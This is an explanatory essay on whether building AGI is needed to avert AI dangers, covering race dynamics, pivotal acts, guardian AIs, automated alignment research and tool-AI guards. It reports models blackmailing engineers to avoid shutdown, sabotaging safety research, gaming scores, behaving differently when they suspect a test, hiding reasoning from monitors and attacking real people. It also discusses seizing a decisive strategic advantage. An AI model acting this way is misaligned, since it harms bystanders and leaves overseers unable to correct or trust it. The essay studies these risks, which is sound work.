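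But the rival will have AI to help it too. Suppose the rival is three months behind at today's speed, and AI makes everyone's research three times as fast. The rival catches up in one month. In that month the careful company does three months' worth of alignment work, as much as it would have done without the speed-up. The company gains only if AI speeds up its alignment work more than the rival's research. If its better models make alignment research ten times as fast, it gets ten months' worth of work done. If alignment is harder to automate than ordinary AI research and goes only twice as fast, it gets two months' worth done.

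The careful company also has to stop at the right point. Bensinger and colleagues note that within a year, AI programs for the board game Go went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. If AI passes through the useful stage that quickly, a company could easily stop too early to learn much, or too late to be safe.

All these estimates assume that a rival has to build its own model, but a thief who copied the leader's model could end the lead overnight, and the leader's best model is the one most worth stealing. Amodei gave better protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as a main reason for delaying Anthropic's next training run. If spies had a 10% chance of success each month, the company would have only a 53% chance (0.9 to the sixth power) of keeping its model to itself through a six-month pause. It might not notice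 the theft, and would then continue the pause while its rival finished the work.

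## The proposal that one AGI should stop all others

Even if the first developer of AGI avoids a fatal mistake, others will follow within months or years, and any of them could make that mistake. In the guardian form of the necessity claim, the first developer therefore uses its aligned AGI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

A hypothetical example shows the proposal's appeal. Suppose the first AGI is safe, but five other projects will follow, each with an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If nobody stops them, humanity's chance of survival is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. If the first developer uses its AGI to shut down all five, and the attempt has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, the chance of survival is 70%.

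To do this, the developer would need a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom's definition of this as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". Shutting down its rivals would be a pivotal act, a term some researchers use more widely for anything that decisively improves humanity's prospects. Under the wider definition, an AI might copy the minds of fifty alignment researchers into computers and run them 10,000 times faster, giving each about 190 years of work a week. That would not harm any rival, but most of the debate is about acts that would.

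### Three versions of the guardian

Yudkowsky argued for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expected AGI to kill everyone. He wrote that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the powerful developers all held back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software stopped improving worldwide. A weak, safe AI would not help, because it could not prevent a careless company from building a strong one six months later. He concluded that somebody has to act while only one or a few projects have AGI.

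Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", in which microscopic machines find and destroy the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not advocate this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take. He also argues that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning acts that would stop every other project but need only an AI too weak to be dangerous. He reasons that if such an easy act existed, people could probably already do it without AI.

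Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build AGI, imagined a guardian that would stay in charge for longer. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AGI that has access to worldwide surveillance and controls a huge number of robots. It would block dangerous technologies, including some in biology and nanotechnology, while people worked out how to create a much more intelligent AI safely. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its built-in goals or quickly making itself more intelligent. It would also avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considered a nanny that would prevent superintelligence forever.

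The "entente" strategy puts a group of countries in charge instead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by "scaling quickly", securing its chip supply and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would offer a share in AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer and no longer competing. His main fear in this part of the essay was AI-powered dictatorship, not misaligned AI, so the entente would guard against only some of the dangers. It could also guard against misalignment if it prevented reckless AI projects among its own members.

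### What a guardian needs

The proposal requires an AI powerful enough to stop all others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which rejects the strategy, says its supporters have yet to answer basic questions about how intelligent the AI must be, what weapons would be decisive, whether other countries could retaliate, and whether an AI could win by persuasion alone. Supporters tend to answer with comparisons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one from Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming to others as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

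In June 2026 Amodei compared a country with powerful AI to an army of Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He thought the comparison might hold even if the other country were only three years behind. But he later estimated that the American lead is rarely more than a year. The entente therefore needs either a much longer lead or progress so fast that a lead of a few months gives the same advantage as one of three years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a large gap will open, because catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it.

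The AI must also be safe enough to use at full strength. Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the need for a pivotal act, compares running it to running a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless its safety features keep working. The developer could not practise, since people would notice the first failed attempt to destroy every GPU. Yudkowsky would accept an AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, but he did not think developers were on course to meet even that standard. He therefore expected the attempt to fail, which helps explain why he now campaigns for an international halt.

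Goertzel thought his nanny would be much easier to make safe than a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute disagreed, arguing, according to *Nanny AI*, that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of friendly AI. An AI that does not rewrite itself does avoid one hard problem, but people would still have to state its goals correctly, which Goertzel admits is "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He wanted the nanny to be as far above humans as humans are above apes so that it could supervise people. They would therefore have little ability to correct it if it misunderstood its goals.

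The careful developer must do all this before its rivals finish, and then give up or share the power it has gained. Giving up power may be hard, because even if a guardian destroyed every advanced chip, factories could make new ones, and somebody would have to keep watching the factories. Goertzel called his 200-year term somewhat arbitrary and suggested relaunching the nanny if people had still not solved the problem by then, so a temporary guardian could last indefinitely even if everyone kept their promises.

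### Harm from the intention alone

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone has an AGI. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first company with AGI should shut down the others by force. His examples of force included hacking into rivals' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or threatening to do so.

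A company with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate hostility to the rest of the world. Critch expected other institutions to stop trusting it and refuse to work with it. An "us against the world" attitude would get harder to maintain as the team grew, and staff would start to suspect newcomers who questioned the plan. Once the company had a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them. People who left would also tell rivals about the plan. The rivals would fear for their own safety and take more risks to finish first.

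Critch accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. He denied that the first developer must therefore stop the others itself. Before building AGI, the developer would probably have other startling systems, which it could show to influential outsiders who could help bring in regulation. In the example with five rival projects, suppose these demonstrations have a 60% chance of persuading governments to shut them all down safely. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.33, or 73%, slightly better than with the pivotal act. If the chance of persuading governments is below about 55%, the pivotal act is better, as long as the plan itself does no harm.

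Yudkowsky answers that gentler measures, such as using AI to improve public debate, would not stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later. A defender of pivotal acts can add that by the time a developer knows governments have failed, it may be too late to prepare anything else. This is a good reason for somebody to prepare for an emergency, and Critch agreed that somebody should. He wanted humanity to have ways to disable runaway AI hardware, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he objected to AGI companies developing them.

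Events in 2026 gave Critch some support. After Claude Mythos Preview showed how well AI could attack software, Amodei found policymakers more open to acting on AI. But no government has since shut down rival AGI projects, as Critch's alternative would eventually require.

Critch also wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to believe in pivotal acts. Four years later, the critic CA23 inferred from Anthropic's behaviour that it was heading for one. If rivals infer the same, much of the harm Critch described could follow even if Anthropic has no such plan. A commenter in *Pivotal acts means something specific* would drop the term because it encourages people to look for heroic actions, when people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways.

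### Tegmark's objection to the entente

The physicist Max Tegmark answered Amodei's proposal in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if the West races to AGI, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He called this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either reaches AGI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

He argued that people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so "scaling quickly" would probably produce an AGI that nobody could control. He wrote that most alignment work on language models had trained them not to say bad things, when the aim should be for them not to want bad things. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and he considered research on controlling such combinations extremely primitive.

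Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He thought a company that claimed to have a secret plan would be lying, because even a company that lost the race would want the winner's AGI to be under control, and so would have reason to share its plan. A commenter replied that several people had published sketches of plans, including one for keeping powerful AI under control. Another commenter argued that developers could reach high confidence by combining several imperfect safeguards, without the numerical guarantees Tegmark wanted. These replies show that people are working on the problem, but not that they will solve it before AGI arrives.

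The strongest defence of the entente starts from the fear of permanent dictatorship. Suppose dictatorships have a 60% chance of dominating the world if people keep control of AGI but the democracies do not take the lead. If people have only a 30% chance of keeping control, the risk of such a dictatorship is 0.3 × 60%, or 18%, and the risk of losing control is 70%. Even if the entente completely succeeded against the dictators, it could remove only the smaller risk. If people have a 95% chance of keeping control, the risk of dictatorship is 57% and the risk of losing control is 5%, so the entente looks much more sensible. Tegmark and his opponents may agree about how bad a dictatorship with AGI would be, and disagree mainly about the chance of keeping control.

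Tegmark replied that even people who fear dictatorship more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. Both sides could develop powerful AI that they can control, and continue to deter each other as they do now. Tegmark had also said that he had yet to hear an argument about China that made sense in a suicide race, and another reader asked what the United States should do if China were determined to build AGI as fast as possible. Tegmark is right that the United States would gain nothing by losing control of its own AGI first. But American restraint would not save anyone if China carried on, so the United States would still need a way to make China stop.

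Amodei has since moved somewhat closer to Tegmark's position. In September 2026, Amodei called building AI too fast "reckless", although he still wants democracies to lead.

### Two careful groups

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are both close to AGI. Each believes that it is careful and the other is reckless, and each plans to use its AGI to shut the other down. Alder thinks its AGI has a 70% chance of being safe if Alder uses it today, and 90% after six more months of testing. It gives Birch's AGI only a 40% chance of being safe, and thinks Birch is as likely as not to finish first in that time. Alder therefore estimates humanity's chance of survival if it waits at 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40%, or 65%. Because this is lower than the 70% chance if it acts today, Alder decides not to wait.

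Birch has made the same calculation about Alder. The two are equally careful, and if both had waited, the risk would have been 10% whoever finished first. Because each planned to be the guardian, the world faces at least a 30% risk. Under the proposal, each company should hurry, hide its progress, and strike before the other can. The proposal can't be limited to the careful company, because each believes that it is the careful one.

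A defender can reply that real groups differ, and that one may well be right about the other. But then the groups need evidence that both accept, such as inspections by people neither employs. If Alder could see that Birch was just as careful, it would have no reason to rush, and the two might even merge. A company that plans a surprise attack has to keep secrets, though, and secrecy makes this kind of checking impossible.

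The danger is greater if the groups are countries with armies. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) asks how an attempt to gain such an advantage would look to other powers. Even a government that didn't think the other side evil could attack the data centres first for fear that the guardian was misaligned, since it would have to trust its enemy's word that the AI was safe.

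### Who may impose the protection

People sometimes have a right to use force without asking everyone's permission, as when a passer-by tackles a man who is about to set off a bomb in a crowded station. A supporter of pivotal acts can argue that a reckless AGI project is like the bomber and endangers far more people. But everyone in the station can see the bomb, whereas experts disagree about whether a given AGI would be dangerous. The passer-by also does not keep control of the station afterwards. The comparison works best for a narrow guardian that only disables unsafe AI. It does little to justify Goertzel's nanny, which would also be told to abolish disease and scarcity.

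Goertzel conceded that a nanny would require something like a world government, which could come about if the most powerful governments cooperated or if one group installed the nanny without asking. He found the idea odious, but he thought the same of government in general and considered both necessary. His whole answer to the possibility that someone would find a fatal flaw soon after the launch was "Oops." He also addressed the worry that the developers might secretly program the nanny to obey only them. He replied that others would probably capture the developers and torture them for the password, and he thought an open, international and democratic project would make such a betrayal less likely.

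His rule against doing what a strong majority would oppose offers people some protection, but the AI would have to predict what they would oppose, and people who disagreed with its prediction could not vote it out. The rule also protects only large majorities. If 55% of people objected to constant surveillance, the AI might decide that this majority was not strong enough and continue the surveillance.

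Amodei's coalition can more plausibly claim consent, at least from its members. In his 2026 version, each country keeps full authority over its own affairs, and any country that meets the coalition's standards can join. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and accept safeguards for civil liberties. Countries outside would have less choice, because the coalition would deny them advanced chips and Amodei wants the disadvantages of staying out to be clear. A poor country that joined because it could not otherwise get AI-designed medicines would have consented only in a limited sense.

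Another problem is who would restrain the coalition. A writer in Current Affairs accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to give the American military more power. Elections could put that power in the hands of leaders the coalition's founders would never have trusted with it. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both. But a guardian strong enough to stop every rival could also overcome most of the people who might check it.

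A guardian would be most legitimate if the major powers created it together, with inspectors from each. But governments that trusted one another enough to do that could probably also agree to limit AI development directly. They might still want a guardian to catch small, hidden projects that break the agreement, but that would be a much more limited job than taking control of the world.

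## The premise that safety research needs the most capable systems

Every plan discussed so far, from a defending AI to a guardian, requires somebody to know how to make a powerful AI safe. According to the research form of the necessity claim, nobody can learn this without building very capable AI. The claim combines two ideas that need separate evidence. One is that researchers need capable systems to study. The other is that they need capable systems to do the research, because people are too slow to finish it in time. A person could accept either idea and reject the other. For instance, they could believe that the research requires a very capable AI, but that this AI could run its experiments on small, harmless ones.

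### Capable systems as objects of study

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compared using a pause to work on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers the models of 2026 an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

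How well small AI models can stand in for more capable ones depends on the research question. Biologists worked out much of the genetic code, which humans share, using material from the gut bacterium *E. coli*, though they could not use bacteria to study grief. Small AI models may likewise show how training changes behaviour in general, but researchers cannot learn how models deceive people from models too weak to attempt it.

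In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. No 2023 model could have caused this kind of incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Researchers could not have discovered this behaviour by studying a chatbot that was unable to attack anyone.

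Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall", a burst of progress in safety once a system capable of AGI exists. Until then, researchers can develop theories and study weaker systems, but they don't know what design AGI will have. Afterwards they can study the real system in confinement, raise its capabilities slowly and look for the ways it fails. They may also be able to use it as an assistant. Bostrom imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, several years at roughly the pre-AGI pace, and then only slow, fundamental research. The windfall is one reason he would often favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it.

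But Bostrom's model assumes the windfall rather than deriving it. The assumption is plausible, since engineers usually find more faults in a machine than in a drawing of it, but it requires that researchers can trust what they observe. In one version of the model, the chance that a system fails a safety test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk therefore passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of which one the researchers have. Bostrom acknowledges that such tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at measuring moderate risks. The model also leaves out the possibility that an AI behaves differently because it recognises the test.

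### Subjects that recognise a test

Models suspecting that they are being tested is already a practical problem. When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure that Anthropic used. Investigators read the model's internal activity for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. They found strong signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little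 or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested will look safer than it is. The attack by Mythos 5 suggests the opposite danger, that a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation will do things it would otherwise avoid. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

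Researchers are also finding it harder to see how models reach their decisions. Until recently, they could learn a lot from the reasoning that models write out as they work. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. For example, Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

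More capable models therefore have more important behaviour to study, but that behaviour is harder to interpret. If an AGI-ready system could recognise when it was being tested and reason without revealing its reasoning, the safety windfall Bostrom expects might be much smaller, or researchers might wrongly believe they had received it.

### Lessons from older models

Even if safety research needs capable models, it may not need more capable ones now, because researchers may still have a lot to learn from existing ones. Amodei's "gold mine" argument supports this view, and he uses it to argue for pacing.

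*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how much researchers could still learn from an older model. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, various kinds of extra training. They then used three tests to measure how often it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

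| Extra training | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing the bait in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethics and values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

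Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests, and it also led to better behaviour in a separate, broader audit. Training on situations like the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in such audits, so it could have hidden the problem without solving it. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than only showing it examples.

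Sonnet 4 was far behind the most capable models by the time these results were published, but its age was an advantage. Its main training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that training could not have included descriptions of the test, as a newer model's might have.

The experiment supports Amodei's point about 2023, since a model too weak to act as an agent could not have blackmailed anyone to save itself. But it counts against the idea that researchers always need the newest model. If researchers take a year to explain why a model misbehaves, and its developer releases a stronger one every three months, they will be four models behind when they finish, and building the next model sooner would put them further behind.

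In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that some methods carry over to new situations and others do not. Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model misbehaved much more in one test when its character in the story had a name other than Claude.

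Poor generalisation can support either side. It means that a basic problem remains unsolved in models researchers already have, which is a reason to keep studying them. But a method that works on Sonnet 4 may also fail on a stronger model, so developers have to test it again on each new one. Having to test the method before releasing a stronger model does not mean they need to build that model to test the method.

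A better reason to build stronger models is that some failures may not appear in current ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. If the worst problems are still to come, researchers might study today's models for years without encountering them. This is a reason to increase capability eventually, in small steps and with time to investigate each one. A developer who hurried through several steps could miss the stage when a new failure was visible but still mild.

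### Capable systems as researchers

In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for using AI as a researcher because alignment may require a lot of work very quickly, and human researchers are slow and few. He focuses on a milestone he calls an "alignment MVP", a first system that can safely automate alignment research. The name comes from the business term "minimum viable product", and the computer scientist Jan Leike inspired the idea.

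Leike had already tried to build something like this at OpenAI. In July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever began leading its Superalignment project, which aimed to create an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI would then run many copies of it to work out how to align superintelligence. The company gave the project four years and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power, and he moved to Anthropic.

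The team's best-known experiment used a weak AI model to teach a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* explains why this resembles people overseeing an AI smarter than themselves. The strong model learns from the weak model's attempts at good answers, and researchers then measure how well the strong model performs. At worst it does no better than its teacher, but researchers hope it will use its greater ability to do what the teacher was trying to show it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents, which found better training methods than human researchers had.

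Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe a similar system in detail. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, in small AI models. For each failure, the process worked like this:

1. Four agents read earlier research and wrote a survey of it.
2. Five research agents each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before they could see any results.
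3. Monitoring agents checked the code for cheating, such as copying a stronger model's answers, and made sure that it matched the paper.
4. The research agent used its method to train the small model for about half an hour.
5. A separate evaluator scored the result and disqualified the method if the model had become clearly less capable.
6. The research agents compared their scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

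The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. If the untrained model had scored 40 out of 100, the agents would have raised its score to 91 and the humans to 52.

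That comparison favors the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing how it performed. The agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have done well partly by luck. So Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run and the humans $150, so the same budget buys far more attempts by agents.

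In this experiment, only the model acting as the researcher needed to be very capable. Most of the models it studied were small enough to run on a good laptop. The researcher was an existing model, so this kind of work does not require AGI.

Harder research may require more capable systems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier model on tasks whose results people can verify, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

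Supporters of the claim that AGI is needed to avert AI dangers can argue that existing models are good at refining solutions to measurable problems, while the deepest problems need a more capable researcher. But a more capable researcher can also work on making AI more powerful. Lermen (2026) cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. A company that builds an automated researcher for safety has to keep it on safety work, even though the same system could help the company overtake its rivals.

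### Who checks the automated researcher

Developers must solve much of the alignment problem before they can safely trust an AI to do alignment research without supervision. Until then, people have to check its work. Chen and colleagues could do this fairly well because they chose failures that existing tests measure. But no test can directly measure whether a superintelligence would remain safe after people lost the ability to correct it.

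*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. That research would end in an overall estimate of how likely the next AI is to be safe, based on many separate results. The paper warns that errors in those results may be correlated, because the AI agents doing the research share training data and methods and are sometimes copies of the same model. The estimate could then be badly wrong even if each result were reasonable by itself.

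Suppose five studies test for a dangerous flaw, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about 1 time in 3,000. But if there is a 10% chance that all five rely on the same false assumption, and that assumption hides the flaw, they will all miss it at least 1 time in 10. A developer who treated the studies as independent would underestimate this risk by a factor of more than 300.

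Human researchers can make the same mistake, and they also share assumptions. Automation makes these errors harder to catch because it produces so much work to check. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes one project in which a researcher who knew the task well failed to notice that an AI agent had spent some of its time gaming the score.

Deliberate sabotage would be worse. UK AISI tested whether models playing research agents inside an AI company would continue an attempt to sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advises caution about these figures, partly because the models increasingly recognise tests. Even a rate of 1% would matter in a project with thousands of experiments, though an error in one experiment may be easier to find than an error that every agent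 repeats.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith proposes starting with the work that people can check most easily. He suggests that AI could do a huge amount of experimental work to improve the methods for checking AI research, including ways to detect a model that is secretly working against its developers. People would then use the better methods to supervise harder research. This order is sensible and can begin with existing models. It will fail if the first methods miss the kind of error that matters most later, because AI agents will base the next methods on the flawed ones.

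### A climb to Armageddon

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question whether successful safety research would help at all. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is a safety measure, but it will only let her climb to a height from which the fall may kill her, so a friend should refuse.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

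1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen. One of their definitions is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome will probably be.
3. Safety measures will probably allow AI to become more powerful before it first fails.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, developers should not make AI safer. Suppose the first failure would kill 10,000 people without a certain safety measure, but 10 million with it, because the failure would come later and involve a more powerful AI. The measure would then reduce the expected number of deaths only if it had a greater than 99.9% chance of preventing failure altogether. If the later failure would kill only 20,000 people, a chance above 50% would be enough.

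Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that failure isn't certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety has to be almost perfect and depends on fallible people and machinery, while causing damage takes no precision. An AI that helped with safety would also be able to do more harm, and a brief period in which the harm outweighed the help could be enough to cause failure. Another reply is that people can limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues welcome ordinary measures of this kind but doubt that any would work against a very powerful AI.

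A stronger objection is that the size of the first failure is the wrong thing to worry about. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first attack to succeed will then be larger. They reply that AI is a less certain case, because the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself, and saving people from small AI accidents might attract investment and bring the final disaster sooner.

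This reply shows how much the argument depends on what people do after an early accident. Falling from a low height helps the climber only if she then stays on the ground. If developers repaired the damage and went on building stronger AI, leaving out safety measures would add an early disaster without preventing the later one.

The premise that safety work makes AI more powerful has some historical support. Safety researchers, including Amodei and Leike, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT, whose success drew heavy investment into AI.

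But some safety research gives developers a reason to stop building more capable systems, rather than helping them continue. The investigation of Mythos 5 did not make the model more useful to anyone. It gave developers and governments evidence that a capable model would attack people while admitting that this would hurt them. Such evidence can reduce the harm from the first serious failure, provided that somebody is willing to stop because of it.

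## The premise that nothing short of AGI would be enough

AGI is necessary only if every less dangerous way of protecting people would fail or arrive too late. That premise is the hardest part of the argument to defend, because a single alternative that worked in time would refute it.

Whether an alternative is "enough" also has to be judged against the danger that would remain with AGI, since neither would reduce it to zero. Suppose relying on a careful developer's AGI leaves a 20% risk of catastrophe. Without it, misuse carries a 20% risk and misaligned AI another 20%, for a total of 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). A measure that halves only one of these risks brings the total down to 28%, which is still worse than the 20% with AGI. Two measures that each halve a different risk bring it down to 19%, which is slightly better. A supporter of the premise therefore has to show that the alternatives fall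 short even when combined.

### Powerful tools without AGI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to "close the gates" to systems with all three, while developers keep building what he calls Tool AI, which has only one or two of these traits. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, is intelligent but not general or autonomous. Aguirre expects such tools to provide most of what people want from AGI, including better medicine and more secure software.

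Governments would enforce this mainly by limiting computation, because powerful AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies make. Aguirre's example is a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for training a system and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. Below the cap, the developer of a system with all three properties would have to guarantee its safety, and would normally be liable for any harm it did.

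The proposal mainly addresses loss of control and the concentration of power in a few companies. It does less to prevent misuse, because someone could use a protein tool to design a toxin.

The main weakness of a cap on computation is that computation is only a rough measure of what an AI can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would then need about 4 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below the cap. Aguirre answers that an international agency could lower the cap as algorithms improve. But a lower cap affects more harmless systems and is harder to enforce.

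### A guard that does not act

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a more specific tool, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would produce theories that might explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. The system would not pursue goals or act in the world.

Such a system could guard against AI agents. Before an agent ran a command on a power company's computers, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the command would cause serious harm. Ordinary software would block the command if that chance were above a set limit. The limit must be very low because agents take many actions. If an agent takes a million actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

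The guard would protect people from misaligned agents and from some misuse, since it could also block what a malicious user asked for. But it can't stop an agent whose owner never installed it, so a law would have to require it.

A sceptic can also doubt that developers know how to train a very capable AI without goals. Bengio and his co-authors reply that much of the danger comes from training AI to imitate or please people, and that they would instead train theirs only to explain what it observes. This is a reasonable research plan, but nobody can rely on it as a defence yet.

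### When a tool becomes AGI

Bengio told the *Guardian* in June 2025 that a guard must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. So a guard against AGI would have to be about as intelligent as AGI, and probably as general.

Whether that makes the guard AGI depends on the definition. If AGI is any AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, the guard qualifies, and people would have built one AGI to protect themselves from others. By Aguirre's definition it does not qualify, because it has no autonomy. But the necessity claim is meant to justify a dangerous step, so the definition matters less than whether the guard would be as dangerous as the systems it guards against.

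Bensinger and colleagues argue that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. An AI that runs a year-long engineering project has to notice obstacles and find ways around them, and it may treat people who interfere as one more obstacle. If they are right, an AI that can complete such projects without supervision cannot be only a tool.

A guard has an easier job, since it answers one short question at a time. It may need to work out what a cunning agent would do next, but it can do that without sharing the agent's goals. The greater danger is that the guard's owner could ask it for the best next step towards seizing power, carry out the answer, and ask again. A simple program could automate this loop, which would make the guard part of an agent. This would take little extra computation, so limits on computation would not prevent it.

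The guard may not have to be as capable as the agent. A customs officer who cannot identify a powder can still refuse to let it through. A weaker guard could likewise block every action whose effects it could not predict, though it would also block many useful ones. Companies with strict guards would then lose customers to companies with lax ones, unless the law required everyone to be equally strict. The less capable the guard is, the more of these useful actions it would block, and the more it would depend on regulation.

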